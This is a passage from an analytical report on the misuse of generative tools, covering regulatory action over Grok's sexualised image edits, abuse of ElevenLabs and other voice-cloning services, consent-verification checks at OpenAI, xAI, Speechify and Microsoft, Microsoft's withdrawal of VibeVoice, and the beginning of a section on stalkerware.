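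Regulators have focused on what the company owed the public before anyone misused the tool. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its case on January 12. On February 3, it concluded that it could not investigate how Grok makes illegal images as a standalone tool, because the Online Safety Act covers chatbots only in certain cases (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of Communications determined xAI out of jurisdiction*). It kept the case against X, so its investigation, like the restrictions, covers X but not the standalone tool.

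In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok with their own accounts. On October 14, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content, according to its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found that some accounts without age verification could see pornography that X was supposed to hide from them. X fixed the fault, which had little to do with Grok. Ofcom has made no provisional finding against X and promised an update before the end of 2026. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

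The European Commission ordered X on January 8 to preserve its documents about Grok, and later opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act. The case was still pending on December 3, when Vergnolle published. She argues that X had to assess Grok's risks because Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that a platform must not be able to leave a product out of its reports at will. She also doubts that Europe needed its new ban on nudification tools more than enforcement of the older law.

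In January, Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok, and the attorneys general of 35 US states and territories, including the District of Columbia, wrote to xAI. They asked it to delete the images, act against the users who made them, and let everyone on X decide whether Grok may edit their content, according to *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit* from the D.C. Attorney General's Office. The last demand comes closest to a consent check, though it would protect only people who have an account and know about the setting. California's attorney general separately ordered xAI to stop and gave it five days to report what it was doing, according to *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* from the California Department of Justice.

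Baltimore sued xAI in March under its consumer protection law, according to Insurance Journal's *Baltimore Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual ‘Deepfakes’* (2026), and Virginia and Oregon sued under theirs on November 23. These laws let them argue that the companies misled people about the safeguards, which is easier than holding a platform liable for what its users request. Virginia says X's January announcement was misleading because people could still make the images in the app and on the website. It is seeking up to $2,500 for each wilful violation. In September, a federal judge in California refused to pause or transfer a proposed class action by women whom users had targeted, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

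xAI has also gone to court against a law. Minnesota banned apps and websites that let people make non-consensual sexualised images from August 1, with fines of up to $500,000, and xAI failed to get the ban blocked, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). The company said it had no quarrel with outlawing the spread of fake nudes of real people without their consent, but that Minnesota's law went far beyond that, News From The States reports. Before its stock market listing, SpaceX told American regulators that the legal risks connected with Grok came to more than €460 million, by Clubic's conversion.

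## ElevenLabs' open beta for voice cloning

The speech company ElevenLabs opened a voice-cloning tool to everyone, saw people abuse it within days and began charging for it. xAI took the same step three years later, in January 2026, when it put Grok's image editing behind a subscription. The premise that abusers outnumber benign users is much weaker for voice cloning than for nudifiers, because narrators, dubbing studios and people about to lose their speech all have an obvious use for a cloned voice.

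### The first weekend

Piotr Dabkowski, a former Google engineer, and Mati Staniszewski, formerly of the data company Palantir, founded ElevenLabs to turn text into realistic speech. In late January 2023 they launched a public beta that could read text aloud in a ready-made voice or clone a new voice from about a minute of clean recording. Users could upload a recording of anybody, and the clone would then read up to 2,500 characters of whatever they typed.

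On Sunday, January 29, users of 4chan posted clips of celebrities saying things they had never said. Journalists at Vice heard an imitation of the actress Emma Watson reading from *Mein Kampf* and one of the commentator Ben Shapiro making racist remarks about a congresswoman. In another clip, an imitation of President Biden announced that he was sending troops to Ukraine. Some of the clips were harmless. One post with a large collection of clips also linked to the ElevenLabs beta, which suggested, but did not prove, that the clips were made with it.

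ElevenLabs responded the next day on Twitter. According to Engadget's *A new AI voice tool is already being abused* (2023), the company saw its technology "being overwhelmingly applied to positive use" but also "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases". It asked the public for advice and listed some options:

- Ask for payment details or full identification before anyone can clone a voice.
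- Have users read out a set text, to show that the voice belongs to them.
- Drop the self-service tool and check each cloning request by hand.

The first option helps to establish who the user is, and the second whose voice it is. Checking by hand could do both, but it requires paid staff. PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes* reports that ElevenLabs said "free anonymous accounts" had made the malicious clips, and that it chose to restrict cloning to paying customers. Free users kept the ready-made voices. The company admitted that a paywall "won't always prevent abuse" but expected it to make people less anonymous and more careful. It also said it could trace any clip to the account that made it, and promised a public tool for checking whether a clip came from ElevenLabs.

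This restriction was fairly well targeted because it removed only cloning from free accounts and left speech synthesis available. (OpenAI later withheld its cloning model, Voice Engine, and Microsoft withdrew one called VibeVoice.) But a small fee deters pranksters more than fraudsters who hope to steal thousands of dollars. By May 2023, when cloning already cost money, the security firm Recorded Future (2023) found criminals discussing how to use cloned voices to impersonate executives and deceive people by phone. It chose ElevenLabs as its case study because the service was among the most accessible and popular. The fee probably stopped many abusers but prevented a much smaller share of the harm.

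### The Biden robocall

In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received a recorded call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them to skip the state's presidential primary and save their votes for November. The call tested most of the safeguards that ElevenLabs had announced a year earlier.

Bloomberg obtained a recording of the call from the state attorney general's office and ran it through the public classifier, which gave a 2 percent likelihood that the audio was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024). Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, then removed the background noise and silence, cut the rest into 155 quarter-second pieces, and compared them with samples from more than 100 speech systems. It concluded that the caller had almost certainly used ElevenLabs. When Bloomberg ran Pindrop's cleaned recording through the classifier, the score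 was 84 percent.

The gap between the two scores matters because the classifier worked best on an original file, and a phone call removes much of the information it uses. Voters who got the call had no file to check, and even journalists who checked a recording got the wrong answer.

Tracing worked better. After learning of Pindrop's findings, ElevenLabs traced the audio to an account and suspended it, according to a person familiar with the matter. But outsiders had to identify the tool first, and by then the calls had gone out. ElevenLabs already required a credit card for cloning, which did not deter the customer. The card may have helped to identify him, although Murphy and colleagues could not establish whether the company had given the card details to the authorities.

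ElevenLabs' rules also allowed clones of politicians if listeners could clearly tell that they were hearing a parody, so a user who uploaded a Biden speech was not necessarily breaking the rules. The company later introduced a "no-go voices" policy, which forbids cloning politicians who are running for office. 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* reports that its journalists still managed to clone Biden.

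The Federal Communications Commission has since fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million and banned AI-generated robocalls. One customer could cause all this because a recording can go out to as many phones as the caller likes, so the number of abusive accounts is a poor measure of the damage from voice cloning.

### Six companies in 2025

Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products, examined six voice-cloning services in March 2025 to see whether a customer could copy someone's voice without permission. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concludes that four of them failed to take basic steps against this. NBC Miami gives the results for each company:

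| Company | Check on consent | Result | Price of a clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Tick box | No real barrier | $5 |
| Speechify | Tick box | No real barrier | Free |
| PlayHT | Tick box | No real barrier | Free |
| Lovo | Tick box | No real barrier | Free |
| Resemble AI | Recording made in real time | Testers got past it easily | $1 |
| Descript | Recorded statement of consent | Somewhat effective | Free |

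Some news reports say that five companies failed because they include Resemble AI, which had a technical check that didn't work.

In January 2023, ElevenLabs suggested asking users to read out a set text. More than two years later, Consumer Reports could still clone a voice on its service by ticking a box. The company did check the speaker's voice for its more elaborate "professional" clones, so the finding presumably applies to its quick clones.

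The assessment shows how easily someone could abuse these services, but not how many people did. It does help in judging marginal harm, because anyone put off by ElevenLabs' $5 fee could go to three other companies that charged nothing and only asked users to tick a box. A stricter check at one company would therefore have prevented little abuse, though the same check at all six might have prevented a good deal.

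Consumer Reports asked the companies to add a technical way to confirm that the speaker agrees to the cloning. Its *Petition to the FTC and state Attorneys General* (2025) also asks the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, for a rule against impersonating individuals and for liability for companies that knowingly facilitate fraud. The commission's 2024 impersonation rule covers people who pose as government agencies or businesses. A caller who commits fraud by pretending to be someone's grandson is already breaking the law, but the 2024 rule doesn't help the commission pursue him.

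### What the companies have changed

ElevenLabs has added the most safeguards, at least on paper. *Strengthening and protecting elections* (ElevenLabs, 2026), last updated in October, describes several of them. The company compares uploaded recordings with a list of "No Go Voices", which now covers celebrities and other well-known people as well as politicians. Automated systems look for scams, hate speech and child sexual abuse, and can block some content before the software produces it. *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google's SynthID* (Sood, 2026) reports that the company also began adding SynthID, an inaudible watermark developed by Google DeepMind, in June 2026.

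A block on famous voices does not protect private individuals, whom criminals imitate in calls telling families that a relative is in trouble. Watermarks mostly help people who have a file and time to examine it, so they offer little help to a frightened parent during such a call.

The voice check is the safeguard that could protect private individuals. For a professional clone, a user must upload at least 30 minutes of recordings and then read a text aloud within ten seconds. ElevenLabs' software compares the two voices and rejects the request if they don't match. After five failures, the user must ask staff for a manual check.

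But ElevenLabs' *Safety* page mentions this verification only for professional clones, so instant clones may still depend on a tick box. The elections article describes the same kind of check, called Voice CAPTCHA, without limiting it to either kind of clone. An instant clone needs only a minute or two of audio. Somebody who wants to imitate a politician can find hours of speeches, but somebody who wants to imitate a colleague may have only one short video, and the product that suits them better may have the weaker check.

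Speechify has also changed its safeguards, though perhaps only in appearance. By July 2026 it offered cloning only on paid plans, starting at $19 a month, and asked users to read a script as well as tick a box. Law students at the University of California, Los Angeles tested it for the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which is addressed to the FTC and the state attorneys general. They report that neither step prevented them from cloning other people's voices, including a public figure's. The service also generated audio for every scam script they tried, among them a plea for bail money from a supposed grandchild and the New Hampshire message in Biden's voice.

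The Consumer Federation argues that the script is deceptive because people mistake it for a real check. These are an advocacy group's allegations, but the tests are simple and anyone at Speechify could repeat them. If the findings are right, the company has added a step for honest users and hardly any protection for the people whose voices others copy.

There appears to be no comparable published test of Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI or Descript since 2025.

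### The size of the legitimate market

The only figure for a voice-cloning company's user mix comes from its chief executive, Staniszewski, who said in January 2024 that "ninety-nine percent of use cases we are seeing are in a positive realm", as Murphy and colleagues report. Unlike any outsider, he had the logs, but he also had a reason to give a favorable figure, because he was due to announce an $80 million investment the following week.

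ElevenLabs then had 40 employees, five of whom worked on content moderation. Its customers had generated more than 100 years of audio (about 876,000 hours) in twelve months. Five moderators listening full time, at 2,000 hours a year each, would have heard about 1 percent of it. The 99 percent figure must therefore come from automated labels, a sample or an impression, and Staniszewski didn't explain which.

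The figure also describes the mix of uses more than the mix of users. It covers everything ElevenLabs sold, including speech in ready-made voices, which doesn't require cloning anyone's voice. If one percent of the audio was abusive, that was still a year of speech, enough for more than a million 30-second phone calls.

The evidence that honest demand exists is stronger than the evidence that it makes up 99 percent. ElevenLabs' *ElevenCreative* page offers video makers narration and translated soundtracks. The company says on its safety page that millions of individuals and thousands of businesses use its technology, and that it has restored voices to people who lost their speech through accident or illness. NBC Miami's list of legitimate uses also includes helping people with disabilities and translating recordings into other languages.

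But much of this market doesn't need cloning. A publisher can use a stock voice for an audiobook, and Brazil's electoral court can use one to give voters spoken information. So fewer people benefit from cloning than revenue and total users suggest. Most free users may not have wanted the free cloning that ElevenLabs removed in 2023.

The professional clone is stronger evidence. ElevenLabs has sold it for years, even though it is only available on more expensive plans and customers must pass a voice check. The company evidently has enough customers who can prove consent to make the product worth selling. None of the nudifiers in the earlier surveys appeared to depend on such customers.

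### What the fraud figures show

Official figures approach the question from the other side, through the victims. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and for the first time separates those that involve AI:

| Type of complaint in 2025 | Complaints | Of which AI-related | Losses | Of which AI-related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1,008,597 | 22,364 (2.2%) | $20.9 billion | $893 million (4.3%) |
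| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 (6.0%) | $8.6 billion | $632 million (7.3%) |
| Fraudulent business emails and payment requests | 24,768 | 135 (0.5%) | $3.0 billion | $30 million (1.0%) |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 (2.7%) | $929 million | $19 million (2.0%) |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 (0.8%) | $798 million | $7 million (0.9%) |

The $893 million includes losses to scams that used chatbots, fake profiles and fake videos as well as cloned voices. The FBI describes criminals using cloned voices in several types of scam, such as a fake celebrity recommending an investment or a fake executive ordering a payment, but it doesn't report the losses from voice cloning separately. Its closest figure is for "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to these in 2025, about half a percent of the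 AI-related total.

Even that figure could be too low or too high. According to PPC Land, the FBI applies the AI label only when the person complaining mentions AI, and a victim who still believes the voice was real won't mention it. Many fraud victims also never file a report. But the FBI doesn't make clear whether every distress scam in its total involved a cloned voice, and a grandmother who heard a stranger sobbing may later conclude that AI had copied her grandson's voice.

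The larger numbers that campaigners quote are even less specific. The FTC (2026) received more than a million reports of imposter scams in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion. Those reports include text messages about unpaid road tolls and fake bank security alerts, and the FTC gives no breakdown by AI or by voice, so the figures don't show how much cloning adds to the losses. Consumer Reports cited the equivalent figure for 2023 in its petition, and the Consumer Federation cites the 2025 figure in its complaint.

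Family-emergency scams also existed before cloning. In Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025), an executive at Pindrop said that the pace of the scams and the believability of the voices had "fundamentally changed". That is plausible, although Pindrop sells protection against such fraud. A caller who once had to pretend to be a crying grandchild can now sound like the victim's actual grandchild, which probably makes the scam succeed more often. The marginal fraction *m* is then above zero but below 1, and little research exists to narrow it down.

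None of these figures is a count of abusers. One gang can defraud hundreds of people, and a student who clones a teacher's voice to humiliate her does not appear in fraud statistics. Still, the figures allow a rough check on the premise. Suppose that true losses from cloned voices in the United States are $500 million a year, a hundred times the reported $5 million, and that each fraudster takes $50,000 a year. There would then be 10,000 fraudsters. If a million Americans clone voices for honest reasons, about 99 percent of users are benign.

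All of these inputs are guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of 100 before fraudsters outnumbered honest users. Including pranksters and harassers would raise the number of abusers, perhaps by a lot, but probably not a hundredfold.

A 99 percent benign share may not be enough under the break-even rule. If half of the $500 million would have been stolen anyway, cloning causes $250 million of extra loss, and the million honest users must gain an average of at least $250 a year to offset it. A narrator who saves a day in a recording studio gains more than that, but someone who plays with the tool for an afternoon does not.

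### Whose voice it is

The mix of benign users and abusers depends on whose voice people clone. Nearly all of the abuse comes from people who clone someone else's voice, though some people have legitimate reasons to do so. People who clone their own voice can still deceive others with it, but hardly in the ways that worry Consumer Reports, because that fraud depends on sounding like someone else.

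| Whose voice | Example | Passes a check against the user's own live voice? |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | A narrator who corrects a sentence without recording again | Yes |
| Another person's, with consent | A studio that dubs an actor into Spanish | Only if the actor does the reading |
| Another person's, without consent, as open parody | A comedian's imitation of a president | No |
| Another person's, without consent, to deceive or humiliate | A fake call from a relative or manager | No, if the check works |

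In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who clone a voice, 800 clone their own, 150 clone someone else's with consent, and 50 clone someone else's without it. Then 95 percent of all users are benign, but only 75 percent of those who clone another person's voice are. A developer who looked only at the first figure would miss that the risk comes from people cloning voices other than their own.

Suppose that a check against the user's own voice stops 45 of the 50 abusers. It also stops the 150 people who had permission, about 16 percent of the honest users, so its Targetedness Ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.158, or 5.7. A check that lets the other speaker record a statement of consent might stop the same 45 abusers but only 30 honest users, such as those who cannot easily reach the speaker, for a ratio of about 28. Withholding the tool from everyone would have a ratio of 1.

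Descript's recorded statement is close to the second check, and it was the only safeguard of the six that Consumer Reports found at all effective. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) proposes a similar "voice consent gate" and provides example code for developers. ElevenLabs is stricter about professional clones. According to its help pages, customers may clone only their own voice this way, even if another person has agreed. The rule is easy to enforce because the company never has to judge whether permission is genuine, but it prevents studios from using their own accounts to make professional clones of actors.

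A check against a live voice is hardest on the people with perhaps the best reason to want a clone. Someone who has lost their speech to illness has old recordings but can't read a sentence aloud in ten seconds, and someone whose speech is failing may no longer sound like their recordings. For the same reason, they can't give a consent statement in their own voice. The manual check that ElevenLabs considered for everybody in 2023 is still the sensible option for them, and they are few enough that a company could afford it.

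## Voice Engine and VibeVoice: voice cloning withheld and withdrawn

When ElevenLabs opened voice cloning to everyone in January 2023, OpenAI already had a model that could do it. OpenAI did not release that model, Voice Engine, to the public, and today it lets only approved customers copy a voice from a recording. In August 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice, a speech model that anyone could download, and took down the code within ten days. Both companies had good reason to expect impersonation, but only OpenAI could still stop it once it started, because it controlled access to its model.

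### How OpenAI held back Voice Engine

Voice Engine generates speech from a text and a 15-second recording of somebody speaking. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the model learned from recordings paired with transcripts to predict the sounds a speaker would make for a given text. It starts with random noise and refines it, much as Stable Diffusion does, until the result resembles the way the person in the recording would read the text.

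Voice Engine can copy anyone's voice from a recording without being retrained, so OpenAI can control only who uses the model and which recordings it accepts. Stable Diffusion, by contrast, usually needs an extra file before it can depict a private individual, and a site like Civitai can delete such files.

OpenAI built the first version of Voice Engine in late 2022 and tested it internally on public and private recordings. Starting in the summer of 2023, it demonstrated the model to senior policymakers. In September 2023 it used the model to let ChatGPT talk, and in November it began selling developers a service that reads text aloud in one of six preset voices, made from samples by professional actors. Customers could use the service to have a blog post read aloud, but not to clone a voice.

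OpenAI gave cloning itself to a small group of partners, who began testing it privately in late 2023. It planned a launch on March 7, 2024, with prices already set, for 100 developers whose apps had a "social benefit" or were "innovative and responsible", according to BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025), which draws on TechCrunch. After hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creatives, OpenAI cut the number to about 10, according to The Japan Times (2024). On March 29 it announced the model without opening sign-ups.

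OpenAI wrote in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) that imitating people's voices has serious risks, which were "especially top of mind in an election year". The fake Biden call had reached New Hampshire voters two months earlier. OpenAI also wanted to give others time to prepare, above all banks that accepted a customer's voice as proof of identity.

OpenAI barred its partners from impersonating anyone without consent or a legal right to do so. Partners needed the original speaker's explicit and informed consent, had to tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and could not build products that let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used the model. It described no technical check on consent at this stage, but argued that any wide release should have one, along with a "no-go" list of prominent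 people whose voices nobody may copy.

OpenAI named five early partners. The last column is a judgement based on its descriptions:

| Partner | Use of Voice Engine | Needs a particular person's voice? |
|---|---|---|
| Age of Learning, an education company | Voice-overs and spoken replies for children | No |
| HeyGen, a video company | Translating videos in the speaker's own voice | Yes |
| Dimagi, which makes tools for health workers | Spoken feedback in languages such as Swahili and Sheng | No |
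| Livox, a communication app | Distinctive voices for people who cannot speak | Usually not |
| Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute, part of a hospital group | Giving patients back their own voices | Yes |

Three of the five mainly wanted more variety than six presets could offer. OpenAI has since found a separate way to serve such customers. According to its documentation, any API customer can now create a voice without a recording by describing features such as its pitch, accent and apparent age. OpenAI forbids requests to imitate a named person.

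This is good targeting in Anderljung and Hazell's sense. People can get a new voice while copying a real one remains restricted, so the restriction burdens honest users less than it did in 2024. But the described voices work only with GPT-Live, OpenAI's model for spoken conversation. A publisher that wants a long text read aloud in a new voice still has to use a recording.

### The objection that rivals already sold cloning

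OpenAI was withholding something that other companies sold. Fortune's *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone’s voice* (2024) reported on the day of the announcement that a number of start-ups already offered voice cloning, some to the public. Anyone OpenAI turned away could go to ElevenLabs. A year later, BGR reported that people had kept cloning the voices of celebrities and of victims' relatives without ChatGPT. On this view, the marginal fraction *m* was close to zero and OpenAI's caution prevented hardly any harm.

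BGR still thought OpenAI was right, because a cheap tool from the maker of ChatGPT would make abuse easier. It cited the flood of deepfake images that followed the release of ChatGPT's new image generator in 2025. That is only an analogy, but the Grok case supports it. Nudifiers were plentiful in December 2025, yet a tool inside a familiar product still attracted many people who had apparently not been looking for one.

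The break-even rule suggests another reply. If rivals can serve abusers, they can serve honest users too, so a release by OpenAI adds less benefit as well as less harm. Take the earlier example, in which an abuser does 50 times as much harm as an honest user gets benefit:

| Situation | Benefit added per honest user (*b*) | Share of harm that is marginal (*m*) | Benign share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
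| No rival sells cloning | 1 | 1 | 98% |
| Rivals serve 90% of abusers' needs and none of honest users' | 1 | 0.1 | 83% |
| Rivals serve 90% of both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 98% |

In the last row, the existence of rivals that sell cloning makes no difference to the decision. The objection therefore holds only if honest users found the alternatives less adequate than abusers did.

That may have been true of some of them. A hospital cares about contracts and patient records, so it might reject a start-up that a prankster would use. But OpenAI's preview included a hospital, which weakens the objection in its most convincing case. The people who lost most were probably small developers with harmless projects who couldn't get into a group of ten.

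### Custom Voices and the consent check

OpenAI eventually brought cloning to market under the name it had planned in 2024, Custom Voices. Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, announced "broader access" in December 2025 and presented it mainly as a way for organisations to give a customer service agent or brand avatar its own voice. OpenAI restricts it to eligible customers, for safety reasons. Its documentation describes the procedure for copying a voice from a recording:

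1. The customer asks OpenAI's sales team for access, and OpenAI enables the feature for that organisation.
2. The speaker reads out a set sentence, declaring that the voice is theirs and that they consent to OpenAI making a synthetic model of it. OpenAI provides the sentence in 16 languages and rejects a recording that departs from it.
3. The speaker makes a separate recording of up to 60 seconds, which the model will imitate.
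4. The customer uploads both recordings, and OpenAI's software rejects the request if they come from different people.
5. The organisation can then use the voice. It may have at most 20 voices made from recordings, and the same consent recording can serve for several attempts with one speaker.

Access approval is a check on the customer, so only the two recordings address the speaker's consent, and they are fairly weak evidence of it. The consent sentence is always the same and arrives as a file, so it doesn't show when the speaker recorded it. It also names OpenAI but not the customer, so an actor who reads it has not stated who may use the voice or for what. OpenAI's contract with the customer has to set those limits.

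xAI also sells custom voices, and its check requires the speaker to be present. xAI's *Custom Voices* announcement describes two stages. The user first reads a passphrase aloud, and speech recognition software transcribes it and matches it in real time. The software then turns the passphrase and the longer recording into speaker embeddings, lists of numbers that capture what is distinctive about a voice, and compares them. A common measure for two such lists *a* and *b* is

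similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|)

which approaches 1 as the voices become more alike. The company accepts the pair if the score is above some threshold. A strict threshold turns away honest users with a cold, and a loose one may accept a brother or sister. xAI's description gives neither its measure nor its threshold.

xAI's check is designed for people whom nobody has vetted. Any customer in the United States outside Illinois can make up to 30 voices free of charge, according to xAI's *Custom Voices* documentation, updated in October 2026. (xAI gives no reason for excluding Illinois, but the state has a strict law on biometric data, including voiceprints.)

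Some of xAI's statements about the check are hard to reconcile. The announcement promised that nobody could clone a voice from an existing recording, but xAI's *Clone your voice* now invites users to upload one. This may not weaken the check much, as long as the user still reads the passphrase live and the voices match. The announcement also promised verification for every voice, but the documentation for enterprise customers, who can create voices through the API, requires only a reference recording and mentions no passphrase. xAI may rely on the enterprise contract there, as OpenAI partly does.

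Both checks exclude people the companies have used to advertise the technology. xAI lists people who have lost the ability to speak among the beneficiaries, but they can't read a passphrase aloud. In 2024, OpenAI gave the example of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, and whose doctors restored her voice from a video she had recorded for a school project. Having to read a set sentence without a mistake could exclude her today, unless OpenAI makes exceptions.

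Hugging Face's proposal for a consent gate combines features of both. The software writes a new sentence for each speaker, naming the model they are agreeing to, and accepts it only from a microphone. This makes old recordings much harder to reuse. Hugging Face concedes that someone could still get past the gate by using another cloning tool to imitate the speaker. NBC Miami made a similar point about Descript's recorded statement.

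The weakness matters less than it seems to, because anyone who can forge another person's consent already has a fairly convincing clone of that person's voice and could already do much of the harm. The check still stops everyone who has no other cloning tool. Each new tool without a check therefore makes the checks at other companies a little less useful.

More companies are adding checks. Speechify, whose read-aloud script law students had found ineffective, changed the service it sells to developers in September 2026. Until then, a developer could vouch for a speaker's consent by sending a name and an email address. According to Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*, the speaker now has to read a single-use phrase, which Speechify transcribes, and a recording by the wrong person fails. The company gave developers less than its usual 12 months' notice because it considered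 unchecked cloning "a safety liability". Voices cloned before the change still work, and it is unclear whether the change applies to the consumer product the students tested.

Microsoft had required such checks for longer. *Are you talking to me?* describes the launch of Custom Neural Voice, Microsoft's paid service for approved customers. The voice actor records a statement that they know about the artificial voice, and software compares it with the training recordings. Microsoft's newer personal voice service has a similar rule, and the statement must acknowledge that the customer will create and use the voice. Microsoft grants API access only for approved uses.

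| Service | Proof of consent | Who can clone a voice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Custom Voices | Set sentence, compared with the sample | Approved organisations |
| xAI Custom Voices | Passphrase read live, compared with the sample | Customers in the US outside Illinois |
| Speechify for developers | New phrase each time, compared with the sample | Developers with an account |
| Microsoft personal voice | Statement that covers the customer's use, compared with the sample | Approved customers and uses |
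| Microsoft VibeVoice | None | Anyone with a copy |

### VibeVoice's ten days

VibeVoice, a model from Microsoft's researchers, had none of these controls. It turns a script into a podcast or other conversation of up to 90 minutes with as many as four speakers. Users could give a speaker someone's voice by supplying a recording of that person. Microsoft published VibeVoice on August 25, 2025, according to the timeline in Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025). It came in two versions, VibeVoice-1.5B and a larger, more stable one.

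Microsoft must have known about the risk. Its paid services required consent, and it had withheld an earlier research model, VALL-E 2. It called that model "purely a research project" that it had no plans to open to the public, and attached an ethics statement about misuse.

The model card, the description published with a model, also shows that VibeVoice's developers anticipated the abuse. Bezzam's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, an adapted copy of the larger model, still includes it. The card limits VibeVoice to research and prohibits cloning a real person's voice without "explicit, recorded consent", whether for satire, advertising, ransom or getting past a voice check. But it left users to obtain that consent, and the software had no feature for requesting it.

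The card also lists technical safeguards: a spoken notice in every audio file that AI generated it, an inaudible watermark, and logs of requests, from which the developers would publish statistics every quarter. The notice and watermark work only if people run the software as Microsoft wrote it, and programmers had removed DeepNude's automatic watermarks within days. A company learns little from logs when people run the model on their own computers, unless the software sends the logs back. Microsoft could have kept useful logs of a demonstration on its own servers, but only for the people who used it there.

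By September 4, Microsoft had taken down the code and the models, according to a community copy of *VibeVoice* (2025). The next day it restored the project page without the code and explained that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". The original notice, preserved in a December copy of Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), added that the project would stay disabled until Microsoft was confident that such use was "no longer possible". No developer can meet that condition once other people have copies of the model. Microsoft later dropped it, and the notice now states only that the company removed the code. Microsoft's *VibeVoice-TTS* documentation has "Disabled due to widespread misuse" in place of the installation instructions.

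Others copied VibeVoice at least as quickly as Microsoft withdrew it. The maintainers of the community copy date their backup to September 4, and two days later they announced that they would add code, which they labelled unofficial, for training the model further. The larger model, which Microsoft no longer offers, was still available from others in 2026.

The smaller version of the model was also still available from Microsoft. In August 2026, its Hugging Face page for *VibeVoice-1.5B* offered the weights as a 5.41-gigabyte download, and the project's front page linked to it. According to the community copy, Microsoft had removed the models, so it may have put the smaller one back. Microsoft hasn't explained why it kept these weights available when it withdrew the code because of misuse. It may have thought the smaller version was too unreliable to worry about, or that removing it would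 achieve nothing by then. The withdrawal did little more than make the model less convenient to use.

Microsoft was more cautious with the next speech model in the series, VibeVoice-Realtime, released on December 3, 2025. It supplied fixed voices in a preprocessed form instead of letting users add a recording, saying this would "mitigate deepfake risks" and make the model respond faster. Anyone who needed another voice had to contact the team. Later that month Microsoft added voices in nine languages and 11 styles of English. In January 2026 it published a speech transcription model, which can't imitate voices.

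Microsoft could have done the same in August. According to the model card, VibeVoice was meant for research into realistic audio dialogue. A conversation among four speakers needs four different voices, but none has to be cloned from a real person who never agreed to it. Fixed voices would have served most researchers, and those who study cloning itself could have applied for access. People can alter an open model, so fixed voices would not have made it permanently safe, but they would have kept cloning from people who simply download a model and try it.

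### What each company learned about its users

OpenAI learned a good deal about the benefits of voice cloning. According to BGR, it told TechCrunch in 2025 that partners were using Voice Engine for speech therapy, language learning, customer support, video game characters and AI avatars, and that it was learning how to make the model more useful and safer. The partners' work also showed how little audio the model needs. Voice Engine restored the young patient's voice from the kind of clip that millions of people have put online, so a stranger could copy most of their voices just as easily.

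OpenAI learned much less about abuse. Even if its 10 developers had been a random sample of future customers and none had misused the tool, that result would be compatible with a large abusive share. If the true share were *q*, the chance of finding no abuser among 10 random customers would be

(1 − q)¹⁰

which is still 5 percent when *q* is 26 percent. So such a trial could rule out only abusive shares above about a quarter. With the 100 developers OpenAI first planned, the limit would be 3 percent, just low enough to satisfy the worked example in the first section, where abusers must make up less than 4 percent of users.

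But OpenAI chose the developers because it trusted them. They had signed contracts, knew that OpenAI was watching, and could not let their own users create voices. The people whose behaviour was in doubt, strangers with a recording of somebody else, never used the tool. Adding more partners of the same kind would have made the figure more precise but no more relevant to how those strangers would behave. Custom Voices has the same limitation today, because the behaviour of approved companies that want a brand voice can't show what an anonymous user would do.

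Microsoft did see how the public used VibeVoice, and concluded that misuse was widespread. It has not published how it found out, how many people misused the model or what they did. Since the model ran on other people's computers, the company probably relied mostly on public posts and reports from others. Those sources would be more likely to reveal a fake celebrity interview than a fraudulent phone call, and would include few of the people who made podcasts without attracting attention. "Widespread" misuse could therefore mean misuse by most users or by a small, conspicuous group.

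Microsoft could do little even with this knowledge because the weights were already public. It could withdraw its code and change its next model, but the people who had alarmed it could keep their copies.

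## Stalkerware

Microsoft had to infer from public traces how people were using VibeVoice. Stalkerware companies can see far more, because their software copies the contents of someone's phone to company servers and their customers write in for help. Hackers have often broken into those servers and published what they found, so outsiders know more about stalkerware buyers than about the customers of any nudifier. Stalkerware doesn't generate anything, but it is the best available comparison because it has been on sale for well over a decade, longer than any other tool with a reputation for attracting abusers.

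### What the apps do and who they are supposedly for

A customer usually needs a few minutes with the other person's phone to install the app, which then hides its icon and runs in the background. *The State of Stalkerware in 2023*, an annual report by the Russian security company Kaspersky, lists the usual functions, which include reading text messages and call logs, following the phone's location, copying its photos and taking pictures with its front camera. The customer sees all this on a web page. Kaspersky writes that on an iPhone, an abuser must first remove Apple's restrictions. The journalist Zack Whittaker points out in *I've investigated 'stalkerware' for five years. Here's what I've learned* that an abuser can also get in through the victim's iCloud account.

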